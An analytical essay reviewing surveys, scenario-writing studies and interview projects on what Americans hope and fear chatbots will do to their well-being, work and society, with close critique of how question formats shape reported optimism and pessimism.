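# What the public expects from general-purpose chatbots: hopes and fears for well-being, work and society

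## Chatbots, and what it means to anticipate their effects

A general-purpose chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language and handles almost any kind of request. The best known is ChatGPT, which the US company OpenAI launched in November 2022. Others include Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude. All of them run on large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce new text. Roughly half of American adults now use a chatbot, for anything from spreadsheets to company. Pollsters and academics have been asking people how they expect chatbots to affect their own health, friendships and jobs, as well as society. People have expressed a good deal of hope and rather more worry.

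Chatbots existed long before ChatGPT, mostly as narrow tools for jobs such as customer service. For *My Future with My Chatbot* (Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2024), 106 people in the US wrote short stories about life with chatbots. The study defines a chatbot as an agent that holds human-like conversations to supply information or carry out a service. Users of a general-purpose chatbot decide what the conversation is for. The chatbot can try to answer nearly any input that its safety rules allow, and it can draw on earlier conversations with the same person, so something like a long-term relationship may develop.

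This freedom makes the effects very hard to list in advance. Someone assessing a program that scores loan applications knows what it does, whom it will affect and which value is most obviously at stake (fair treatment), and can go straight to asking how often it errs and against whom. Someone assessing a chatbot has none of those starting points. In March 2026 the polling company Ipsos (2026) surveyed US adults for the research group Epoch AI. Among those who had used an AI service in the past week, 80% had at some time used one to look things up, 59% to write or edit text, 37% for technical work such as programming, and 10% for friendship or companionship. Accuracy matters most in some of these uses, while privacy or independence matters most in others.

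The same use of a chatbot can have opposite effects on different people. In *Human Purpose in Peril*, Rainie and Anderson (2026) report that 24% of the language-model users they surveyed in May 2026 rehearse encounters with other people by role-playing them with a chatbot. Rehearsing can lead one shy person to have the real conversation but replace it for another, and nobody could tell which will happen by examining the software.

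### How many people use them

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 5,119 US adults by the nonpartisan Pew Research Center. In February 2026, 49% said they "ever use" a chatbot, and 24% said they did so daily. When Pew asked in August 2024 whether people had ever used one, 33% said yes. Having tried a chatbot once was enough for a yes to that earlier question, so the real growth was probably somewhat larger than 16 percentage points.

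Other surveys give higher figures. Rainie and Anderson found in May 2026 that 65% of adults had used a language model in the past week alone, which seems incompatible with Pew's figure. Part of the gap probably comes from what people count as use. The two surveys nearly agree on ChatGPT (44% ever use it, according to Pew, and 43% had used it in the past week, according to Rainie and Anderson) but differ widely on Gemini, at 24% and 38%. Google shows AI-written summaries above its ordinary search results. When Ipsos asked Gemini users how they had reached it, 47% had seen such a summary and only 39% had typed a question into Gemini itself. Pew asked about search summaries separately, and 60% of adults said they read them. Someone who reads the summaries but never opens a chatbot can therefore count as a user in one survey but not in another.

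The time window also matters. Rainie and Anderson present their 65% as a rise from 52% in early 2025, but the earlier figure, from Rainie's *Close encounters of the AI kind* (2025), is the share who "ever use" a language model, so the comparison mixes two measures. Daily use is even harder to measure. Pew's 24% is based on how people describe their own habits. Less than two weeks later, Ipsos asked users on how many days of the past week they had used an AI service, and those who answered six or seven made up 8% of all adults. By August that share was 19%, according to Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled in six months*, which draws on the same polling series. Some surveys also count users differently. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) gives a Census Bureau figure of over half for June 2025, but this includes anyone whose household contains a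 user.

Differences between samples must also play some part, because Verasight's *2025 August AI Survey* (2025) had already found that 59% of adults asked a chatbot a question within a month, five months before Pew's fieldwork. "About half" is a fair estimate for early 2026 but probably too low for the autumn.

### What counts as an anticipated impact

An anticipated impact is an effect that a person expects or imagines a technology will have, rather than one they have already experienced or someone has measured. For example, "A chatbot will make me lonelier" names a cause, a change and the person affected, and places the change in the future. Several other kinds of statement about chatbots sound similar, and surveys often report them alongside anticipated impacts.

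One is a general attitude. Someone who says "I don't like chatbots" expresses a feeling, but doesn't say what they think will happen. In Pew's survey, 63% of adults said that AI is advancing too quickly, but a person could say this because they fear loneliness or unemployment, or without any definite fear. (The question was also about AI in general. When asked for the first kind of AI that comes to mind, 29% named chatbots, while 8% thought of robots or science fiction.) Attitude and expectation can even conflict. A woman who enjoys her evening conversations with a chatbot may expect to grow lonelier because she enjoys them.

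A probability forecast is closer to an anticipated impact, since it concerns a future effect. Rainie gave 500 users of language models a list of outcomes in January 2025, and 63% thought it very or somewhat likely that within a decade these models would cause social isolation by replacing much of the communication between people. Respondents only rated the likelihood of an effect the researcher had chosen, so it is unclear whether those 63% would have mentioned isolation unprompted. A person may also imagine becoming lonelier in great detail and dread it more than anything else on the list, yet consider it rather improbable. People can anticipate an impact without estimating its probability, so a count of how many people describe an effect doesn't measure how likely they think it is.

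Reported experience is what users say has already happened to them, such as "since I started using a chatbot I see less of my friends." When Pew asked chatbot users whether using chatbots helps or hurts their relationships with other people, 72% said neither, 15% said it hurts and 13% said it helps. Three months later, Rainie and Anderson found that 69% of adults expected AI to weaken the bonds between people a lot or somewhat. These results are compatible, because the 69% includes people who have never used a chatbot, and the question was about the future effect of AI as a whole on everybody's relationships. The 69% figure is therefore not evidence that chatbots are damaging friendships now. Reported experience can also mislead, because users have to judge cause and effect in their own lives, and someone who has drifted away from his friends may not connect this with the chatbot.

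Finally, a statement about chatbots can be a wish, such as "I want a chatbot that sends me back to my friends." The speaker is describing what would be good, and may think it will never be built. Wishes are especially hard to keep out of hopeful material. A participant who writes about a chatbot that cures a widower's loneliness might be predicting this or merely longing for it. Kieslich and colleagues told their writers to be creative but also believable and plausible, which encourages stories about what the writers expect without guaranteeing them. They then asked separately why the effects mattered to the writers, so that the writers could explain their values there.

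### Good or bad, and for whom

One way to sort anticipated impacts is by whether the person describing them considers them desirable or undesirable, whatever a researcher might think. Almost everyone would consider growing lonelier undesirable, but a milder change, such as fewer phone calls from relatives, would bother some people and please others. Kieslich and colleagues recorded both kinds of impact so that participants would not have to think only about harm, as they would in a conventional risk assessment.

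An individual impact affects a particular person's life, such as their health, skills, relationships or job. A societal impact affects something people share, such as the level of employment, the quality of public information, trust or the distribution of power. "A chatbot will make me lonelier" describes an individual impact, while "People will stop joining clubs, and the clubs will close" describes a societal one, although the second could easily result from many instances of the first. Kieslich and colleagues give such spill-over as one reason for distinguishing the two levels. The scale and severity of an effect also differ between levels, and the values people bring to it may differ too.

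The line between individual and societal impacts is hardest to draw for employment. Kieslich and colleagues class a character's loss of a job to a chatbot as an individual impact, and a general rise in unemployment as a societal one. If a chatbot halves the time an office worker needs for a monthly report and she goes home earlier, that is a desirable individual impact. If her manager then notices that the team can do with one person fewer and dismisses her colleague, that impact is undesirable but still individual, even though it affects someone else. The effect becomes societal only when the same thing happens across many offices and jobs of that sort become scarce.

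So "societal" cannot simply mean "other people". Surveys that ask about the effect on "you personally" and then on "society" have no proper place for the dismissed colleague. A respondent who is worried about him will most likely put the worry under society.

False information is difficult to classify. Kieslich and colleagues treat a character's use of a chatbot to spread falsehoods as misconduct, which they list under undesirable individual impacts, but they list a general growth of misinformation under undesirable societal impacts. The first choice is debatable, since the victims are the readers rather than the person using the chatbot. A modest difference between two categories may therefore partly reflect how the researchers defined them.

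### Why researchers ask people who are not experts

Much of this research belongs to anticipatory governance, the practice of thinking through a technology's possible effects and acting on the harmful ones before they become entrenched. Early action tends to be cheaper and more effective. Because nobody can predict the future with certainty, researchers consider a range of possible futures instead of a single forecast, usually by consulting specialists or reviewing the scientific literature. Kieslich and colleagues object that experts have biases too and may overlook what a technology will do to groups they do not belong to. They also cite research in which developers of AI systems were too optimistic about them even when the systems performed comparatively badly. There is some evidence that experts and the public see different effects. In Elon University's July 2025 poll, 1,005 US adults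 answered questions that the university's researchers had earlier put to several hundred experts, and the public was considerably more negative about what AI would do to human curiosity, creativity and decision-making. A list drawn up by experts alone would have given those worries less weight, though the poll does not show that the public is right.

Lay people seem to be in no position to forecast technical change, and in the same poll the public was more likely than the experts to answer "don't know". Kieslich and colleagues largely concede this. They write that some of the stories they collected may be unrealistic, but that the hopes and fears in them are real and can guide assessors on where to look first. That is a sensible defence of using the stories, provided that nobody later treats them as predictions. Ordinary people do know their own circumstances, including who they would talk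 to if the chatbot were not there, and no engineer can supply that knowledge. Expectations also affect behaviour whether or not they are accurate. In Pew's survey, 54% of the adults who do not use chatbots gave concern about how their personal information will be used as a major reason. I think the choice of whom to ask would be a more serious problem than the public's limits as forecasters.

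## What people write when asked to imagine life with chatbots

Several research teams have let people raise their own hopes and fears instead of rating a list. The most direct attempt concerning chatbots is a study by Kieslich and colleagues. It used scenario writing, a method in which participants write stories and researchers code each one for the effects it describes. The writers came from the pool of people who take part in paid online studies through the company Prolific, so they were not a cross-section of the public.

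### How the researchers collected the stories

The researchers recruited 135 fluent English speakers living in the US. Participants first answered questions about themselves, including how often other people treat them with less respect, how interested they are in AI and how often they use chatbots. They then read a description of "AI-based personal chatbots" with a screenshot of ChatGPT. The description listed uses such as summarising a text, translating, explaining an issue simply or scheduling an appointment. It also listed four limitations: inaccurate answers, the processing of sensitive personal information, bias from the training data, and a poor grasp of context.

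Participants had to write about 300 words of fiction with a setting, characters and a plot that leads to some impact on "users and/or society". The story had to take place five years ahead in the writer's own society, so most are probably set in 2028 or 2029. The survey software rejected stories shorter than 1,000 characters. A separate statement about the writer's values had to be at least 50 words. The whole task took about 45 minutes on average and paid $9.75. The researchers promised another $2 to the writers of the stories they judged to be in the best tenth.

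The researchers discarded 15 stories that were about some other technology or about nothing relevant. To keep out stories written by AI, they forbade AI assistance, blocked pasting into the text field, and had participants confirm that they had written the story themselves. Even so, the detection program GPTZero rated 16 stories as at least 80% likely to be AI-written. When the researchers contacted the 16 writers, 14 did not dispute this and withdrew, which left 106 stories. Such detectors sometimes flag human writing and miss AI writing, so the final set may lack a few genuine stories and include a few written by AI.

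The researchers coded the stories by comparing passages until themes emerged, then recording whether each type of impact was present in each story. A story in which the heroine gains three separate benefits therefore counts once under desirable individual impacts. The paper does not report how often two coders agreed, which matters for borderline categories such as job loss.

### What happens in the stories

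About half the stories (51) are about private everyday life, where the chatbot is typically a scheduling assistant, a smart-home device or someone to chat with. Another 21 are about business, followed by creative work (15), medicine (9) and education (6). Law, politics and science together account for six.

Desirable individual impacts occur in 47 stories (44.3%), mostly feeling better or getting more done. Characters gain confidence, lose weight or find a better balance between work and the rest of life. In some stories, people in distress, such as those with depression, benefit most. In a statement of values, which was not fiction, one participant described a chatbot as "a friend, an ear, someone or something that can listen". Other characters learn faster, win promotions, earn more from a small business or collect more likes on a dating platform. In a few stories the chatbot helps with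 human relationships, for instance by advising someone on how to talk to teenagers.

Undesirable individual impacts occur in 40 stories (37.7%), and many are the opposite of the desirable ones. Some characters lose their creativity, critical thinking or social skills instead of learning. "The more we use AI, the more dumb we're all going to become," wrote one participant. Other characters become absorbed in conversation with the chatbot and end up isolated instead of finding company. The stories also include useless customer-service bots, chatbots that use private information against the user's will, and characters who cheat in exams or deliberately spread falsehoods. Some characters lose their jobs because a chatbot takes over the work, or because they trust the chatbot too much and hand in something bad.

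Twenty-six stories (24.5%) described undesirable effects on society, often mass unemployment and fiercer competition for the remaining jobs. Writers frequently also described the growing power of a few technology companies, and one complained that "people are making tech just to make it because it will sell". Others expected more misinformation. Some wondered what would remain distinctively human, and one defended craftsmanship, arguing that an AI "can't create meaning out of what it makes".

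Only five stories (4.7%) describe anything good for society. In these stories, communities use chatbots to work together on common goals, or easier translation and language learning help people from different cultures understand one another. In one story chatbots narrow the income gap, and in another they help fight discrimination at work, though its author did not explain how.

### What the counts show

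Kieslich and colleagues call the anticipated impacts "largely balanced" between desirable and undesirable, and say that a larger proportion of undesirable impacts appeared at the societal level than at the individual level. This is true of the shares within each level, as the last column shows, but not of the totals, since 40 stories describe harm to individuals and only 26 describe harm to society.

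| Level of impact | Stories with a desirable impact | Stories with an undesirable impact | Undesirable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 47 | 40 | 40 of 87 (46%) |
| Societal | 5 | 26 | 26 of 31 (84%) |
| Either level | 47 | 54 | 54 of 101 (53%) |

The totals in the bottom row are sums of figures from the paper's exploratory regressions on the writers' backgrounds. Among White and non-White participants respectively, 18 and 29 described any desirable impact (47 in total), and 30 and 24 described any undesirable one (54 in total). "Largely balanced" is thus a fair description of the stories as a whole, but a poor one of the societal impacts they describe, where harms outnumber benefits by five to one. Even if five of the 26 societal impacts coded as harmful were really beneficial, 68% of societal impacts would still be undesirable.

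The totals also allow some inferences that the researchers do not draw. Desirable impacts of any kind appear in 47 stories, and desirable impacts on individuals also appear in 47, so all five stories in which society benefits must also include a benefit to an individual. By contrast, 12 stories include harm to both individuals and society, and 14 include harm to society alone.

Very few writers can have put both a hope and a fear into the same story. The counts for the two kinds of impact, 47 and 54, add up to 101, which is five short of the 106 stories. The number of stories with no recorded impact must therefore be five more than the number with both a desirable and an undesirable one. Participants were explicitly told to describe an impact, so stories with none should be rare, and stories with both must be rarer still.

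This weakens one of the paper's main conclusions, that individuals see a lot of value for themselves but undesirable consequences for society. Some participants wrote about a benefit to a character, and others wrote about damage to society. Many people may well hold both views, but the counts don't show this, and surveys that ask the same person about both are better evidence. The researchers also write that most of their respondents were concerned about broader societal implications, not malfunctions. That can't be right as it stands, because only about half of the stories contain any harm and three quarters contain no harm to society.

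### How much the task shaped the answers

The briefing probably shaped some of what people wrote. Participants had just read that chatbots can be inaccurate and process sensitive information, so a story about a wrong answer or a privacy violation is weak evidence that its writer would have raised the problem unprompted. The same applies to the hopes about scheduling and translation, which the briefing also mentioned. But participants did not simply repeat the briefing. It mentioned bias, yet the researchers do not report biased answers among the harmful themes. I would put most weight on unemployment, isolation and the loss of skills, because they recur throughout the harmful stories even though the briefing did not mention them.

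Asking for a story would tend to exaggerate harm, because a plot usually needs something to go wrong. So would the bonus, which gave writers with mild expectations some reason to make them more dramatic. It is less clear why either would exaggerate harm to society and not to individuals, for whom stories with benefits slightly outnumber those with harms. The format more likely distorted the results by producing few societal impacts of any kind. Three hundred words about a character leave little room to discuss the unemployment rate, and the wording "users and/or society" allowed people to ignore society altogether.

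The sample also limits what the study can show. The writers' average age was 37, more than half had at least a bachelor's degree, and all were comfortable enough online to earn money there. Kieslich and colleagues acknowledge that they did not reach people with low digital skills, who may have the most to fear if chatbots answer every phone call. Stories from 106 volunteers are enough to show that an expectation exists, but the percentages shouldn't be generalized to the American public. The stories are also fairly old for research on chatbots, since Kieslich and colleagues presented them at a conference in June 2024, before much of the growth in chatbot use.

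The method is good at turning up ideas that nobody would have put in a questionnaire. One participant expected chatbots to lead people to abandon religion, another thought that isolation would lower the birth rate, and a third thought that chatbots would divide society further. A pollster listing twenty harms would be unlikely to include the loss of religion, yet a believer might consider it the most serious of all. A single story is very weak evidence of how common the fear is. Even in a random sample of 106, one mention would be compatible with a true share anywhere from almost nothing to about 5%. The researchers sensibly suggest asking faith groups about it.

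Stories also show how a chatbot might lead to a particular effect, which a survey answer leaves out. "Worried about job loss" covers both a worker replaced by a chatbot and one who loses her job because she trusted its mistakes. The first might want protection from dismissal, while the second needed a more reliable chatbot or better training. Hopes are sometimes just as specific. One participant thought chatbots would be particularly useful to people with ADHD who need guidance through the day.

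### Asking for lists instead of stories

When their answers don't need a plot, people can consider the good and bad effects of a use side by side. In *Particip-AI*, Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) collected such answers from 295 people in the US, again through Prolific. They recruited equal numbers from five ethnic categories and two age groups, so the sample was more varied than most online ones, though still not representative.

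Participants read about an imaginary "Tech-X" that, much like ChatGPT, can converse, write, draw and answer questions about almost anything. They also read about "Tech-X 10", a version from five to ten years later with expert knowledge and connections to other devices. They listed tasks for each, chose the one they thought the technology would change most, and described the benefits of using it for that task, then the harm it could do through misuse and failure. Unusually, they also had to imagine that nobody ever developed the technology for this task, and describe the harms and benefits of doing without it.

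For Tech-X, 45.7% of the roughly 1,000 suggested tasks belonged to personal life, such as summarising email or planning meals. Only 5.2% were specifically about work, although many others, including writing and data analysis, could be done at work. Just 0.3% were about solving problems of society, but that share rose to 8.7% when the same people suggested tasks for Tech-X 10. The scenario study might well have produced more than five hopeful stories about society if it had described a more powerful system, since people who have just read that a chatbot can schedule appointments have little reason to imagine it curing diseases.

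Participants mainly expected their chosen task to bring saved effort and personal growth (52.5% of participants), economic gain (43.7%) and easier access to information and other resources (35.9%). Nearly a third (31.9%) mentioned progress on societal problems, chiefly medical care and scientific research. When they considered misuse, 35.3% named social or psychological harm, including manipulation, misinformation and damage to mental health, and 32.5% named economic harm. When they considered failure, economic harm was the most common answer (33.6%), but 29.8% now named injury or ill health, a natural concern for tasks such as diagnosing patients. These answers don't show whether people are hopeful or fearful on balance, because participants had to describe both benefits and harms.

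Participants raised over-reliance more often when asked about doing without the technology than when asked earlier about misuse or failure. When asked about misuse, 9.5% mentioned it, and when asked about failure, 6.8% did. But when the same people were asked what would be good about never developing the application, 26.4% said that people would depend less on technology. Another 20.7% mentioned learning skills and knowledge, and 13.2% mentioned relying more on one another. Over-reliance can result from a chatbot that works perfectly, which is probably why so few people thought of it when asked about misuse or failure. If few people mention a worry in an open-ended study, the reason may only be that no question brought it to mind.

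These counts don't measure importance either. Participants rated how large each effect would be on an eight-point scale. Those who mentioned saved effort and personal growth gave an average of 5.1, while the 8.1% who mentioned a better social life gave 6.8. Economic harm from failure was mentioned often but rated 4.6, compared with 6.3 for physical harm.

At the end, 83% said that their application should be developed, but this is a weaker endorsement than it sounds because they were judging their own ideas. Mun and colleagues found that this judgment depended more on how good or bad people thought it would be to go without the application than on the benefits and harms of having it. Three researchers coded about 80 people's answers by hand, and the language model GPT-4 coded the rest. On answers coded by both, agreement about benefits was only moderate (0.51, where 0 is the level expected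 by chance and 1 is perfect), so the smaller percentages are uncertain and a gap of a few points between two themes means little.

### What Reddit posts add

Researchers can avoid influencing the answers by reading what people have already written. For *The public attitude towards ChatGPT on reddit*, Xu, Fang and colleagues (2024) analysed nearly 24,000 posts and comments from the discussion site Reddit. They used topic modelling, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same texts. A person then has to decide what each group is about. The researchers settled on seven topics, which they arranged under user perception, technical methods and impacts on society.

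One group of words, including "market", "jobs" and "impact", can reasonably be read as discussion of the economy. Others are much harder to interpret. The researchers take "gif", "gypsy", "trump" and "spider" as a sign that people discuss ChatGPT's place in politics and entertainment. They read "bot", "please", "message" and "action" as requests for technical help, but these look more like words from the standard notice that Reddit's moderation software posts automatically.

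Xu and colleagues also report that 61.6% of the entries were favourable, but their software scored the emotional tone of the words, not whether people expected benefits. "I'd love to know how many of us will still have jobs" could score as favourable because of the word "love", even though the writer is predicting job losses. The period they covered also begins in June 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT came out. The study provides some evidence that people discuss jobs and the arts without a researcher's encouragement, but shows little beyond that.

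### Interviews with 80,508 Claude users

The largest open study by far is Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026. Over one week in December 2025, the company invited everyone with a Claude account to an interview, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. The interviewer was a version of Claude that Anthropic had tried out earlier on 1,250 professionals. It asked a fixed set of questions, plus follow-up questions based on the answers. The interviews were about AI in general, but everyone interviewed used a chatbot.

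The interviewer asked people what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand. Claude then classified each person by their main hope. The most common was doing better and more meaningful work (18.8%), followed by personal growth or well-being (13.7%), help with managing daily life (13.5%) and more free time (11.1%). Solving large societal problems, most often in healthcare, was the main hope of 9.4%. That figure is low partly because the question asked what AI would do "for you".

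The follow-up questions changed some of the answers. Many people began with productivity, but when the interviewer asked what this would make possible, they spoke of their families or of time to read. A questionnaire would have recorded only the first answer. But people who are repeatedly asked for a deeper purpose are likely to give one, whether or not they had it in mind before.

Claude could assign each person more than one category of concern, and assigned 2.3 on average. Unreliable answers were the most common concern (26.7%), ahead of jobs and the economy (22.3%), the loss of human autonomy (21.9%) and the decline of people's own thinking (16.3%). About 11% had no concerns. Anthropic also separated what people had experienced or seen for themselves from what they expected. A third of participants mentioned that AI helps people learn, and nine in ten of those had already benefited. Workers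 losing their livelihoods to AI was mentioned by 18%, but only 4% of all participants had seen it happen. Some of the answers, particularly the hopeful ones, are therefore reports of experience rather than predictions.

Unlike in the scenario study, the same person often expressed both hope and fear. Those who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it. Part of the difference between the studies must come from the procedure, since the interviewer asked everybody about both hopes and fears. Anthropic replies that if the questions alone produced the link, it should be about equally strong for every subject, but hoping for economic gains and fearing displacement were much more weakly linked. This is a good argument that some of the connection is real, but it doesn't show how much.

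The sample is very large but not representative, because it consists of people who already found Claude useful enough to keep using and were willing to spend time talking to it about AI. They described their hopes first, and the researchers left out those who did not answer the question about concerns. In a second report on the same interviews, *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), Anthropic adds that it invited only holders of personal accounts. It also warns that Claude inferred people's occupations and other details from what they happened to mention, and could have been wrong.

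The company interviewed its own customers through its own product, so it has an interest in the result, and some customers may have been polite. Still, 11.7% complained that AI is too restricted and 10.8% that it is too agreeable. The figures also depend on the categories the company chose. In the main list, 27% were concerned about unreliability, compared with 37% in a separate analysis that counted any substantial mention during the interview.

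Cotter, De and Kumar (2026), in *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI's Contributions*, object to the method. They argue that a human interviewer can notice tone and demeanour, share experiences with the person and reflect on how her own background affects the conversation, and that Claude can do none of these. They also point out that Anthropic did not disclose the instructions behind the follow-up questions. This seems to me the more serious problem for anyone who wants to use the percentages, because without those instructions outsiders can't tell how far the interviewer steered people towards particular hopes. The first objection mainly weakens Anthropic's claim to have conducted rich interviews. Cotter and colleagues accept that the exercise produced qualitative data, and counting what people mention requires less mutual understanding than explaining what it means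 to them.

At almost the same time as the interviews, Anthropic (2026) also commissioned a conventional survey, in which YouGov showed 51,993 Americans a list of 20 possible harms from AI in November and December 2025. It found that 64% were at least somewhat worried about job loss and 56% about people becoming unable to think for themselves. In the interviews, only 24.6% of North Americans brought up jobs or the economy. The two groups differ because the survey included people who never use AI, and they worry more. But even among Americans who use AI at work every day, 54% were worried about job loss, more than twice the share in the interviews. So about a quarter of users bring up jobs unprompted, and roughly as many again probably share the worry but mention it only when asked.

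## How hope and fear are measured and weighed

The same public can look evenly divided, ambivalent or clearly pessimistic, depending on which answers a survey offers. Nearly all the large surveys ask about "AI" rather than chatbots, and most record what respondents expect or feel, not what has already happened to them.

### Three meanings of "balanced"

Kieslich and colleagues called the expectations in their stories "largely balanced" after comparing how many stories contained good and bad effects. Applied to a whole public, "balanced" can mean that there are as many optimists as pessimists, or that individual people are ambivalent, holding a hope and a fear about the same thing at once. People also call something good "on balance" when they judge that its benefits outweigh its harms.

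In a hypothetical office of ten people, two expect only good from chatbots, two expect only harm, and six expect to save time but become worse at writing. The office is balanced in the sense that it has as many optimists as pessimists, but six of the ten are ambivalent. If all six care more about their writing than about the time saved, eight of the ten will say that chatbots do more harm than good. A newspaper could correctly report any of these results.

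If three more enthusiasts and three more opponents replaced the six ambivalent colleagues, the office would still have as many optimists as pessimists, but it would be split five to five on whether chatbots do more harm than good. A manager would have to treat the two offices differently. The ambivalent colleagues might all welcome a chatbot that corrected their drafts but left the writing to them, while almost any decision would annoy half the staff in the divided office.

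### One set of answers, four summaries

In February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues asked US adults what impact AI would have on society over the next 20 years. They found that 16% expected a positive impact (4% very positive, 12% somewhat positive) and 40% expected a negative one (20% very negative, 20% somewhat negative). Another 31% expected an equally positive and negative impact, and 13% were not sure. A journalist could report these results accurately in at least four ways.

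| Summary | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Net score | 16 − 40 | −24 |
| Positive share of those who took a side | 16 ÷ (16 + 40) | 29% |
| Share not expecting a negative impact | 16 + 31 + 13 | 60% |
| Share expecting a positive impact | 4 + 12 | 16% |

The net score is the percentage expecting a positive effect minus the percentage expecting a negative one. It is useful for comparing questions or years, but it doesn't show how many people expect neither. A public that is 38% positive and 62% negative would also score −24, as would one that is 24% negative and 76% undecided. The score is also slightly less precise than the percentages behind it. Pew's margin of error for the full sample is 1.6 points, which works out at about 2.3 points for the net score.

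The 29% figure excludes 44% of the respondents, and a careless reader will take it to mean that three in ten Americans are optimists, when the true figure is 16%. The 60% figure is more misleading. It is the share who did not expect a negative impact, but 84% did not expect a positive one, so anyone who quotes one of these figures should quote the other. "Only 16%" is accurate, but readers may assume that everyone else is a pessimist, when fewer than half of them are.

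All four summaries also leave out how strongly people feel. Pessimism was more intense than optimism as well as more common. Five times as many people expected a very negative impact as a very positive one, while 20% expected a somewhat negative impact and 12% a somewhat positive one.

The 31% in the middle are hard to interpret. Some may expect great benefits and great harms, others may expect little of either, and others may have had no opinion. Pew's figures suggest that people without an opinion mostly say so when they can, and that most of the people in the middle had a view. Among people who had heard nothing about AI, 14% chose the middle answer and 50% said they were not sure. Among people who had heard a lot, 32% chose the middle and only 8% were not sure. Just 127 respondents had heard nothing, which gives a margin of error of ten points, but the gap between the two groups is large.

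### What each type of question hides

The middle answer is harder to trust when the question has no "not sure" option. In June 2026 Pew Research Center asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), 9% were more excited, 52% more concerned and 37% equally both. Anyone with no feelings either way had to choose one of these answers or skip the question, and only 1% skipped it. The question also measured feelings rather than expectations.

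Gallup, another US polling company, works with Bentley University to ask whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. In May 2026, 39% of the 3,270 US adults interviewed chose more harm, 9% more good and 52% equal amounts (Gallup, *Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026). The answers show people's judgement instead of their mood, but not how large they expect the effects to be. Someone who expects AI to cure cancer and wreck the labour market can give the same answer as someone who expects it to change little. In its report on the 2024 survey, Gallup described the middle group as seeing a "net neutral effect", a description that hardly fits people who expect both great benefit and great harm.

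Forced-choice questions offer no middle answer, so they produce clear majorities but can't record ambivalence, and they count a slight leaning the same as a strong one. In an October 2026 poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, 57% of Americans called AI bad for society and 42% called it good, according to Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026). NBC News polled 1,000 registered voters in late February and early March, and The Washington Times (2026) reports that 57% thought the costs of AI outweighed its benefits, while 34% thought the opposite. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March telephone survey of 1,397 adults, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, 34% expected more good, and 11% gave no opinion.

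Another format is to ask people whether they agree with a statement. Verasight's *No clear majority of Americans say AI's benefits outweigh its risks* (2026) asked 1,000 people in May whether they agreed that the benefits of AI outweigh the risks, and 35% agreed, 37% disagreed and 27% did neither. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster presents, so the opposite statement, that the risks outweigh the benefits, might well have produced a gloomier result.

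| Question to Americans, 2026 | Positive | Middle, unsure or no answer | Negative | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More excited or more concerned about AI in daily life (June) | 9% | 38% | 52% | −43 |
| AI does more good or more harm (May) | 9% | 52% | 39% | −30 |
| Impact of AI on society over 20 years (February) | 16% | 44% | 40% | −24 |
| Benefits or costs of AI greater, registered voters (February–March) | 34% | 9% | 57% | −23 |
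| More good or more harm in day-to-day life (March) | 34% | 11% | 55% | −21 |
| AI good or bad for society (October) | 42% | 1% | 57% | −15 |
| Agree that benefits outweigh risks (May) | 35% | 27% | 37% | −2 |

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser 2026, Our World in Data) compares five high-quality surveys and finds more negative than positive answers about AI in each. The table supports this, although Verasight's two-point gap is within its margin of error. The size of the gap varies widely, and the positive share varies much more (9% to 42%) than the negative share (37% to 57%). So the claim that only 9% of Americans are positive about AI depends heavily on whether the survey offers a middle answer.

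The people in the middle evidently include many who lean towards hope and many who lean towards fear, but it is uncertain which group is larger. The October forced choice had 26 points more on the positive side than Pew's society question and 17 more on the negative side. Quinnipiac's forced choice exceeded Gallup's three-way question by 25 and 16 points. These gaps suggest that the middle leans towards hope by about three to two, but the comparisons involve different people and different wording. NBC asked the same voters two questions and found the reverse. On the first, 26% viewed AI favourably and 46% negatively. On the second, 34% thought its benefits greater and 57% its costs, which added 8 points to the positive side and 11 to the negative.

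Pollsters can also ask about hope and fear separately, so that respondents don't have to choose between them. Ipsos does this in its AI Monitor, a yearly international survey that asks people whether they agree that products and services using AI make them excited, and whether they agree that these make them nervous. In 2026, on average across 32 countries, 51% were excited and 50% nervous, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve*. These averages could reflect almost no overlap between the two groups or nearly complete overlap. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) partly resolves this by stating that in many cases the same people feel both.

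In Quinnipiac's March poll, 35% of US adults were very or somewhat excited about AI and 80% were very or somewhat concerned. These shares add up to 115%, so at least 15% of adults must have been both excited and concerned, which is more than two fifths of those who were excited. The 9% in Pew's survey who were more excited than concerned are therefore a small part of the Americans who feel any excitement.

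Separate questions don't show which feeling is stronger. Someone who is thrilled by AI and slightly nervous gives Ipsos the same two answers as someone who is terrified and mildly interested. Quinnipiac reduced this problem by asking how strongly people felt, and found that 38% were very concerned and only 6% very excited.

Question format also affects international comparisons. In spring 2025 Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they were more excited or more concerned about AI. The median share for each answer was 34% more concerned, 16% more excited and 42% equally concerned and excited. Ipsos surveyed 30 countries at about the same time, and its *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025) reports averages of 52% excited and 53% nervous. Pew's results suggest that worry outweighs excitement by about two to one, while Ipsos's suggest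 that the two are about equal.

Much of this conflict disappears if Pew's middle group counts as both excited and concerned. Then roughly 58% were excited, close to Ipsos's 52%, but 76% were concerned, far more than the 53% whom Ipsos found nervous. This is only a rough check, because medians don't strictly add up. The remaining gap may come from the different countries surveyed or from the wording, since a person can be concerned about AI in daily life without feeling nervous about a product.

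### How people explained their answers to Gallup

Gallup ran into several of these problems while writing questions for its 2026 World Poll, which covers more than 140 countries and has Microsoft as a partner. It tested drafts in cognitive interviews, where an interviewer asks people how they understood a question and arrived at their answer. It interviewed 48 people, both users and non-users of AI, in Colombia, India, South Africa and the UK in November and December 2025. Lau and Nugroho describe the results in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*.

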